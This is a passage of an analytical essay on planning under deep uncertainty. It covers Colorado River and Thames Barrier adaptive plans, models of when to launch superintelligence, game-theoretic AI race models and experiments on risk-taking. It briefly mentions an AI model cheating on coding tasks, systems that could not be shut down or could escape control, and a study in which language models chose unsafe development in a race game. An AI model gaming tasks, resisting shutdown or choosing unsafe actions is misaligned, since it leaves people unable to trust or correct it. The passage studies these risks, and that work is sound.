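The states carried out some of the remedies that helped in most futures. By August 2026, after the lowest winter snowpack on record, Lake Mead and Lake Powell together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963. The Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026), which sets out the river's new management, concludes that the rules in force since 2007 "were not robust enough", even though officials had added measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024.

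The immediate danger is at Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell. If the lake falls below 3,490 feet, water can leave only through outlets, and engineers are not confident these can run continuously for long. In spring 2026 the department protected the dam by releasing up to a million acre-feet from a reservoir upstream. It also cut the year's release to the downstream states by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6 million.

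The Bureau of Reclamation kept the same general method for the new rules. It ran each set of rules through 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026), which runs the modelling software. The bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) says it checked how often each set met its goals across these conditions, and in which conditions it was likely to fail. The most a proposal could take from the downstream states in a bad year ranged from 0.6 million to 4 million acre-feet. The bureau's *Executive Summary* warns that in critically dry futures, even large and unprecedented cuts might not stop the reservoirs falling.

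The seven states could not agree on how to share the cuts, even after their governors met several times with the Interior Secretary. The old rules were about to expire, so the department adopted a ten-year framework that allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, 40% of the downstream states' normal supply. The department will normally set detailed rules for only two years at a time, and will accept a deal if the states reach one.

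The Interior Department (2026) announced in August that the first two-year rules cut deliveries by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. The downstream states have proposed a sharing agreement under which Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. The department will also adjust releases during the year to try to keep Lake Powell at or above 3,510 feet, 20 feet above the dangerous level.

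Lawsuits followed quickly. Nevada sued in August (Rodas, 2026, *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds*), and Arizona asked to join the suit in October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). In December an environmental group sued separately, arguing that the rules fail to protect two threatened fish (Newsday, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules*).

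The 2012 study identified the conditions for failure in good time, but the river still reached a crisis. It is hard to blame the method for this, because seven states can accept analysts' evidence that they all lose if nobody cuts back and still disagree about who should cut. The new rules took effect because the Interior Secretary has legal authority to impose them.

### The Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier protects London from surges of seawater moving up the river. It has ten steel gates, each weighing 3,300 tonnes, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology. The government built it in response to the North Sea flood of 1953, and it opened about three decades later. Its designers expected it to last until 2030.

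In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan for the estuary up to the end of the century. According to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first ten years, the plan sets out several pathways, each a possible series of measures for managing tidal floods, and a procedure for switching between them as climate projections change. The early measures are ordinary, such as maintaining walls and raising them where necessary. The drastic measures come last and include a large upgrade of the existing barrier, a new barrier further downstream and, at the extreme, a permanent barrage across the estuary.

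The agency decides when to act by monitoring a list of indicators. According to its guidance *Taking an adaptive approach*, it checks population, property, habitats, the condition of the defences and new sea level projections every five years, and revises the whole plan every ten. How often the gates close also matters. Brand and Haigh, who worked on a tool for projecting closures, put the limit at an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. The agency plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods, which would reduce closures and help the barrier last longer.

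According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full revision, in 2023, brought forward the deadline for improving defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also moved the decision about the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 and kept all the options open until then. The chosen option is supposed to be in place by 2070.

That date may also be too late. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page records that it published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026. The same month, the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the agency thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* explains that extreme weather has forced the agency to close the gates more often than it expected, which has worn the barrier out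 faster. The IET estimates that a replacement would cost at least £20 billion, but the agency had budgeted £16.2 billion for the entire plan from 2023 to 2100, including a replacement barrier.

A decision in 2040 for a barrier in 2070 allows 30 years for design, funding and construction, about as long as the existing barrier took. If London needs the replacement between 2050 and 2060 and the work still takes 30 years, the agency should decide between 2020 and 2030. If 2050 is right, the agency has already missed the deadline, although the barrier still works and the plan's schedule gives the agency another 14 years to decide.

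An adaptive plan can fail in this way even when everyone follows it. The agency monitored the right things, revised the plan on schedule and moved the deadline forward by a decade. But the trigger depended on an overly optimistic estimate of when the barrier would wear out. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the barrier took 31 years to build after the 1953 flood. The agency replies that it will reconsider the options before its next review in 2030 and that its plan covers a range of climate futures, including a higher scenario for sea level. It could probably also build faster if necessary, at a higher cost. Still, it is sensible to count back from the earliest date a replacement could plausibly be needed, because planning for the average date would be too late about half the time.

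### What planners do when nothing cautious works

Neither group of planners responded to bad news by gambling in the sense of the startup rule. On the Colorado, Bloom responded to the worst futures by looking for options the study had left out, while the federal government imposed larger cuts and shortened the planning period from two decades to two years. On the Thames, the drastic options are expensive, but engineers have built barriers before and have a good idea of what they do, so even a measure as extreme as a barrage would have a fairly narrow range of results. These cases show that a bold response to a failing plan may be expensive without being uncertain, though people looking for one often assume otherwise.

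Planners could respond this way partly because their failures, like the crop losses in the apple moth case, vary in severity. Arizona can lose 760,000 acre-feet and farm less land, which is painful but much less severe than losing the whole river. The cases therefore do not refute the argument for high-variance bets where any shortfall means extinction. They do suggest first checking whether a drastic but predictable option exists. For AI, that might be a long legal halt to training larger systems, if governments could enforce one.

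They also show how an actor can end up with only bad options. If a replacement barrier takes 30 years to complete, planners who start ten years before they need it have to choose something faster, which may mean an untested design or emergency repairs. A gamble could then be rational, but only because of the earlier delay. An actor who is relying on a bold move later should check whether the move will still be available, and whether preparing something safer now would make it unnecessary.

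### Applying the methods to AI

Attempts to use these methods for AI policy have been much simpler. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, assessed twenty policy options across five possible AI futures. An exercise this small can identify a policy that makes sense in only one future, but it cannot replace scenario discovery. If a policy fails in two of the five futures, and those two differ from the others in a dozen ways, nobody can tell which difference caused the failure. The Colorado analysts could answer that kind of question because they simulated each plan in 23,508 futures.

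Anyone can run the break-even condition for a bet in the same way, as a crude model. The cautious path's chance of success can be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the bet's can be 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%. A failed bet can leave none, half or nine-tenths of the cautious path's chance intact. These values make 60 futures. In each, the regret of betting or of staying cautious is how many percentage points that choice lowers the chance of success compared with the other.

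| Chance left after a failed bet | Futures where betting is better | Largest regret from betting | Largest regret from caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all-in gamble) | 3 of 20 | 85 points | 30 points |
| Half | 6 of 20 | 42 points | 33 points |
| Nine-tenths (long shot) | 13 of 20 | 8 points | 35 points |

Betting is better than the cautious path in 22 of the 60 futures. In half of those 22, the cautious path has a 50% chance of success or less, and a failed bet leaves nine-tenths of that chance. Twelve of the 60 futures meet both conditions, and betting is better in 11 of them.

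The regrets are as lopsided as in the carbon tax study. Taking a long shot by mistake loses at most 8 points, while refusing one by mistake can lose 35. For an all-in gamble, the larger regret comes from taking it by mistake, which can lose 85 points. Someone who cannot narrow down the probabilities at all therefore has good reason to try long shots and avoid all-in gambles.

The result changes if people can rule out the optimistic futures. If everyone agrees that the cautious path has at most a 30% chance of success, the largest regret from an all-in gamble falls from 85 points to 25, which is less than the 30 points from caution. So to favour an all-in gamble, a person who thinks the cautious path will probably fail also needs to be confident that it could not have a high chance of success, or have some other reason to give the optimistic futures little weight.

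This toy model also shows that a serious analysis of AI would lack data to test its models against. Robalino and Lempert could reject combinations of inputs that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. The Colorado simulation represents real reservoirs whose levels people measure. There is no record of past superintelligent systems, so the range of futures that analysts accept depends on whose assumptions they find plausible. Adding more runs would not help, because they could all share the same mistake.

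River managers and flood engineers also get repeated trials. The Interior Department sets water releases every year and can correct a poor choice the next year. The Environment Agency learns something about wear and forecasting each time it closes the gates. AI developers also get repeated trials with ordinary failures, such as a model that cheats on coding tasks, and adaptive plans should work reasonably well for those. They do not get repeated trials with the first release of a system that people could not shut down. An adaptive plan can govern the steps before such a release, but it cannot help after a failure.

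### Triggers when the danger moves in months

A trigger works only if the actor can finish responding before the danger arrives, so it must leave time to measure, decide and prepare. When change is slow, a small margin is enough. If the sea rose by a centimetre a year and a new barrier took 30 years, the trigger would have to be set 30 centimetres below the dangerous level.

Suppose instead that some dangerous ability of AI systems doubles every four months, and that testing for it, agreeing on a response and carrying it out take a year. The ability doubles three times in that year, so the trigger must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. The general formula is:

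trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time / doubling time)

If the response takes two years, the trigger has to be at one sixty-fourth. The same trigger is needed if the response still takes a year but the ability doubles every two months. Testing only every six months lowers the required trigger further, since an ability that doubles every four months can grow by a factor of 2.8 between tests.

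A trigger set that low will look like a false alarm to many people. Systems with an eighth of the dangerous ability may be harmless and profitable, and the people who have to act will give up real benefits because of an extrapolated curve, without being sure how steep it is. Bloom's planner needed decades of data to learn that the river was declining and still could not be sure how badly, while an AI developer might have three or four test results.

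Actors can do more about the response time. If a developer has already written the order to stop, rehearsed it and settled who can give it, the whole process might take a month instead of a year. The trigger could then be set at 84% of the dangerous level, where the evidence is stronger and fewer people would dispute it. Governments could likewise pass the necessary laws and set up inspections before they need them. This preparation is cheap compared with a flood barrier, and most of it would be useful at any speed of progress. It also makes later gambles less tempting, since it keeps a safer option available.

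Regulators could also reverse the default, so that development stops if they are slow or divided, rather than continuing as it would under an ordinary trigger. The Colorado River's 2007 rules had an expiry date, which forced the government to act in 2026 after years of failed negotiation. A regulator could similarly grant permission to train or deploy an AI system for three months at a time, and let it lapse unless new tests showed that the system was still within agreed limits. The drawbacks are that developers would sometimes have to halt safe work, and that they would press regulators to renew permissions automatically.

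None of this helps if the actor who sets the trigger can also remove it. The seven states had signed agreements and could take each other to court, and a federal official could overrule them. A developer that promises to pause at some level of risk has usually made that promise only to itself and can withdraw it under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A trigger that has to work within months therefore needs an outside body with the authority to enforce it, already in place before the first warning, because setting one up could easily take too long.

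## Models of when to launch superintelligence and whether to race

An adaptive plan can govern the steps that lead up to superintelligence, but somebody still has to decide when to launch it. In the simplest models, one decision-maker controls the launch date and has no rivals. Adding rivals changes the answer a great deal, because an actor that waits may lose the power to decide.

### Launching as risky surgery

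Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk adds up. The operation carries a large immediate risk, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but may die waiting. In this comparison, everyone alive today is in a similar position, because by default ageing and disease will kill most of them within decades.

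Bostrom's first model is a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if:

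(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is so high because the 1,400 years of life people could have are 35 times the years they stand to lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%.

Doubts about how many years a successful launch would add lower the limit on acceptable risk less than one might expect. Suppose success has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise brings 60. The average is 194 years, and the limit is still 79%. As with the potion that had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a trillion years, a large enough gain dominates the average even when it is unlikely. Few people value their own lives by this average. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he makes each extra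 year count for less than the one before, the best plan is usually to wait somewhat longer.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, each year of safety research cuts the risk of launching superintelligence by a fixed percentage, while people keep dying at the current rate. The table shows the launch delay that maximizes life expectancy. The figures in brackets are for people who discount the future at 3% a year, so that later years of life count for less.

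| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) |
| 50% | none (29 years) | 9.4 years (11 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) |
| 80% | 14 years (76 years) | 14 years (16 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, the best launch date is latest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves by only 1% a year, more people die during the wait than the safer launch would save. If it improves by 50% a year, waiting a few years is enough.

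Without discounting, Bostrom's equations imply a single rule for the whole table. The decision-maker should launch as soon as the risk is at or below:

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the decision-maker should launch once the risk is down to 19%. If it falls by 1% a year, they should launch once it is down to 69%.

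Discounting matters most when progress is slow. Most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, so a discount rate of 3% a year reduces their value to about 33 years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice then drops from 97% to 44%.

Under this rule, the best time to launch also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch when the risk is 48%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

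Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his cases, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He also warns that a pause could backfire. It might come too early and use up people's patience, or push the work into secret military programmes. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once the pause ended. He says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

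### When future generations count

In *Full speed ahead!*, an angry reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only the well-being of people alive today, when many of them also care about what happens after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom leaves out.

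A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper argues that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on slim hopes of immortality. The arithmetic supports this. People in 1700 with 30 years left could have raised their life expectancy by accepting a 95% chance of extinction for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years. If they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive now. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are all that matters in ethics. He wants to know what that consideration implies by itself, since it may be part of a more plausible view.

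One of Bostrom's footnotes shows how much the restriction leaves out. He says the risk in his models could equally stand for the expected fraction of people the launch kills. A 97% chance of human extinction then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, even though the remaining 3% could have descendants.

Counting future generations changes the case against waiting. Individual deaths during the delay are still terrible, but they don't end humanity. If the aim is to maximize the chance of a long future, the relevant danger in waiting is that something else causes extinction first. Suppose the risk of that, *e*, is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to *e* / (*e* + *r*), where *r* is the proportional rate at which launch risk falls each year.

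| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch at this risk, counting people alive today | Launch at this risk, counting future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from about 9 years to 38. The disagreement matters because, at today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in the extra 28 years. The best delay also depends on the risks humanity would face without superintelligence. If other dangers carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, the best delay would be about 17 years, and humanity should launch at a risk of nearly 9%. People who think these other dangers are serious should therefore accept a riskier launch, provided success would end those dangers.

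### Lead time

No single person controls the launch date. Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the front-running developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. How long it can do this before a rival catches up depends on the size of its lead, and he puts current leads at a few months.

If a leading developer stops, its rival can take longer to catch up than the gap between them suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism seems likely wherever rivals learn from each other. Slowing down can still make the world less safe. In some of Gan's cases, domestic safety rules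 reduce the leader's own risk but raise global risk, because a racing follower catches up at a point when both have highly capable systems.

### Gambling when behind

A follower can also try to catch up by taking risks. In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) study two competitors who can make their progress more or less variable but cannot change its average speed. Each competitor's payoff rises with its position, up to a limit. Anderson and Cabral prove that patient competitors take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead.

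The result occurs because the payoff is limited and flattens at both ends, as the S-shaped success curve did. A company with nearly the whole market gains little by extending its lead and could lose a lot, while a company with almost no customers has little to lose. Under some conditions, both players also gamble when they are close together, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. A close race can therefore be riskier than a lopsided one, in which only the follower gambles.

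The follower may also prefer a bet because it differs from the leader's, even if it is worse on average. If both try the same approach, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the gap stays the same. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) showed that the follower therefore picks a less promising path and, on average, falls further behind.

In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), the players can also quit. Both pay to stay in the race, and only the one in front can win. Each can advance at a steady speed or make a risky move with variable results. Their steady speeds are equal, so if both play safe, the follower never catches up. The follower therefore always makes the risky move, even if that move is slower on average, until it is so far behind that it quits.

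A follower would take a terrible gamble only if it were close behind, though, because the worse the risky move is, the smaller the gap at which the follower gives up. A larger prize keeps followers in the race longer and leads them to gamble from further behind. The leader plays safe if the risky move is slower on average. If the risky move is moderately faster, the leader also takes it when the follower is about to quit, hoping to force the follower out.

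These results describe ideal players, and laboratory experiments on races are a better guide to how people behave. The models also assume that a failed gamble sets back only the player who took it. In Liu's model, a follower whose gamble fails loses ground and drops out, but a developer that loses control of a superintelligent system could destroy its rivals and everyone else.

### The suicide region

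Many people expect a shared catastrophe to make rivals more careful, as the prospect of nuclear war did. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In Tan's model, first circulated in December 2025, two players are racing to launch advanced AI. The first to launch pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

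launching first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival launch first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Launching first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Launching makes an expected profit only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, the survival threshold. In the "suicide region" between the two thresholds, a player launches at an expected loss because letting the rival launch first would be worse.

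Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of launching is 10 and the chance of a safe launch is 80%. If each player loses 500 in a catastrophe, the preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 137.5, so the prize is in the region between them.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Player launches first | Rival launches first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
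| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the advantage of going first, but it raises the survival threshold to 1,262.5, so a wider range of prizes falls inside the region.

A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its own launch has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%, going first also prevents an expected loss of 50, which is 10% of the 500 that a catastrophe would cost. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the cost of catastrophe, so the players who fear disaster most may rush most. Both players can believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

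The table omits the case where neither player launches. That outcome is worth 0 to each of them, which is better than the −30 from launching first, so a player that expects its rival to wait as long as it does is better off waiting. The suicide region therefore traps only players who expect somebody to launch. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. This may be realistic, but the trap depends heavily on it. Above the survival threshold the assumption is no longer necessary, because launching is better even if the rival would have waited.

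Tan proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to make a developer deposit money that it forfeits if it launches without independent safety certification. In the example, making a player wait until launching was worthwhile for both players combined would take a deposit of 1,000, twice one player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the loss from global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the region in which a player launches too early. Another way is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 48% would have the same effect as the 1,000 deposit, since neither player would then have much reason to go first.

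### When fear makes a pause rational

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and one that wins after pausing has none. Racing gives a country a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs each country *C*.

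The paper leaves *C* open. For two evenly matched countries, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win, its formulas give these payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

*C* is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be. When *C* is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each country does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above that, pausing is better whatever the rival does. A mutual pause is therefore stable once both countries think *C* is above about 1.6, but a country should pause alone only if it thinks *C* is nearly 9.

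The second figure is so high because one country pausing alone does little to reduce the risk of disaster. A country that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time and then has a 15% chance of disaster, so the overall risk falls only from 15% to about 12%. The risk falls to zero if both pause.

When one country is well ahead, the model can reproduce Anderson and Cabral's pattern. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both countries did the same thing. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses because its lead leaves room for safety, and the laggard races because it sees no other chance of winning.

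The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise *C* and make a pause more likely. Its evidence is mainly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. These show that people worry about AI, but not how much national advantage a government would give up because of that worry. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Neither the limits of the evidence nor these affiliations affect the algebra.

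### What separates the two models

The models differ mainly in how waiting affects the risk. In Tan's model, if one player holds back, the rival launches an equally dangerous system at the same moment. The risk is the same either way, so how bad a catastrophe would be doesn't affect the choice. In the moratorium model, it does, because each country that pauses makes a safe outcome more likely. Tan predicts that even a serious but survivable AI disaster would not slow the race. The moratorium model implies that such a disaster could help if it convinced both governments that losing control would be worse than they had thought.

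The models are closer on mutual restraint than their conclusions suggest. Players in the suicide region would wait if each expected the other to wait, and countries in the middle row of the table would race if each expected the other to race. Over a wide range of assumptions, then, restraint depends on whether rivals can give each other good reason to expect it. An actor that says it must gamble because its rival will gamble is making a prediction, and its own gamble may help make that prediction true.

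Both models also imply that restraint is easier when coming first matters less. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the value of winning, the ratio needed for a stable mutual pause would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8.

Gan models what happens after the rivals agree, which neither of the other models covers, and finds that agreements weaken with time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the level where the leader stopped sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time shrinks from 12 months to under 6 after two years. Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Under Gan's assumptions,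 a mutual pause benefits both countries because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without either losing ground to the other. But mutual racing is also stable, so the countries still have to reach an agreement, and proposed treaties differ in how they would do it.

### When several developers gamble

A gamble that would be rational for one developer can be disastrous if several take it. Suppose three developers agree that the cautious path has a 5% chance of going well, and each has a bold plan with a 90% chance of losing control of its system. If only one developer gambles, the chance of success rises from 5% to 10%. If all three gamble independently, the chance that none loses control is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is far worse than the cautious path even though each developer applied the break-even condition correctly.

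If the first developer to succeed could stop the others from launching, the chance of a good outcome would rise to 10%, the same as with a single gamble. But every developer would want to be first, which would leave less time for safety work and probably lower that chance.

Independent gambles helped the research funders, who needed only one success, but they are worse when a single failure would ruin everyone. If the three developers used the same method and so all succeeded or failed together, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 10% instead of 0.1%. Cabral's follower, which chooses a different path from the leader's to catch up, therefore makes a shared disaster more likely.

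Before using the break-even condition, a developer should ask what the chance of success would be if everyone in its position acted on the same reasoning. If the other two developers are certain to gamble, the last to decide lowers the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 0.1% by gambling too. It may feel that little is at stake, because the loss is less than one percentage point. But the other two can reason the same way, and if all three held back, the chance would be 5%.

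### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can cause the same kind of harm without racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but they judge the step differently. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because the most optimistic member's judgement is enough to make it happen. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

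Suppose a bold plan has a value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. None of the developers is reckless or selfish, and each goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

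Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winning bidder valued the item more highly than anyone else, and so probably paid too much. Similarly, a developer that finds it is the only one wanting to launch should doubt its own estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages members of a group from acting alone, and consider three ways of applying it. Members can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, correct their own estimates for the unilateralist's curse, or defer to the group even if they disagree, for example by following a vote.

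Each remedy helps in the example. If the five developers pool their estimates and act on the average, they go ahead with the harmful plan about 1% of the time. If they follow a majority vote, they go ahead about 3% of the time. If they cannot communicate, each can require its own estimate to be at least 0.8 instead of just above zero. That lowers the chance that any of them goes ahead to about 17%. If the plan were really worth +1, at least one of them would still go ahead about 99% of the time.

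Giving every developer a veto overcorrects. If the plan is worth +1, all five developers approve it only 42% of the time, because the most pessimistic one decides. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that much of what people now recognize as progress came from individuals who defied nearly everyone around them. It notes that a 2013 version of the curse paper admitted that conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

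The objection is good for long shots. If Galileo had been wrong about the planets, other astronomers could have corrected him, so a veto would have risked losing a discovery to prevent very little harm. If an all-in gamble fails, nobody gets the chance to correct the mistake. Blocking 58% of the good gambles may then be acceptable, especially if the developers can wait, gather more evidence and vote again.

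## How people, animals and AI models gamble when they are behind

The race models predict that a competitor who is far enough behind will take risks. A losing competitor may gamble because it improves their chances, or only because somebody else will bear the loss if it fails. The evidence on whether real competitors gamble when they are behind, and whether it helps them, differs between laboratory games, animal experiments, ice hockey and failed savings institutions.

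### Contests in the laboratory

People in experiments often gamble when they are losing. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, showed players their standing partway through a two-person tournament. When a risky tactic was the better choice in theory, 71% of players chose it. The share was 81% when the tactic was the best choice whatever the opponent did.

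*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) describes two earlier experiments with similar results. Nieken and Sliwka gave one player a head start and found that the other tended to take more risk. In an investment game run by Dijk and colleagues, students who were behind bought assets with a small chance of a large gain, while the leaders bought assets with a small chance of a large loss.

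Their own experiment suggests that people also gamble when they have no good reason to. Each of 240 students at Maastricht University watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second. It was more likely to fall than rise, and the student could stop it at any time within 90 seconds. In the contest rounds, whoever stopped at the higher number won €1.50. In the solo rounds, the chance of winning the same prize was the final number divided by 30.

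Carrying on can make sense in the contest. If the number has a 47% chance of rising at each step and the rival stops immediately at 15, a player who waits for 16 has about an 87% chance of reaching it before the number hits zero. But if both players reason this way, each still wins only half the time. In the solo rounds, stopping immediately gives a 50% chance of winning, and carrying on lowers that chance on average. Most students carried on anyway, unless the number was falling very fast.

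| Chance that each step is upward | Carried on in the contest | Carried on alone |
|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 96% | 95% |
| 47% | 82% | 79% |
| 34% | 26% | 36% |

In the middle row, the solo players' average final number was 12.7, so gambling cut their chance of winning from 50% to about 42%, and only they bore the loss. The students all started level, so the experiment doesn't test what people do when they are behind. It does show that risk-taking in a contest is weak evidence that the contest caused it.

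### Simulated AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

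Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback that would wipe out everything a winner had earned. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept their small earnings from each round.

Neither of the experiment's two preregistered predictions was confirmed. Players took as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

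In that analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. But for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a bigger lead was associated with more risk-taking. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that they gamble when they are behind.

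Copying a reckless rival can make sense for each player even though both would do much better if they both played safe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player expects about 5 units from always choosing Safe and about 7 from always choosing Unsafe. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player game, with the same three levels of risk, and compared the models' first five rounds with the human data.

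| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The averages don't show how differently the players behaved. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while humans varied widely at every risk level.

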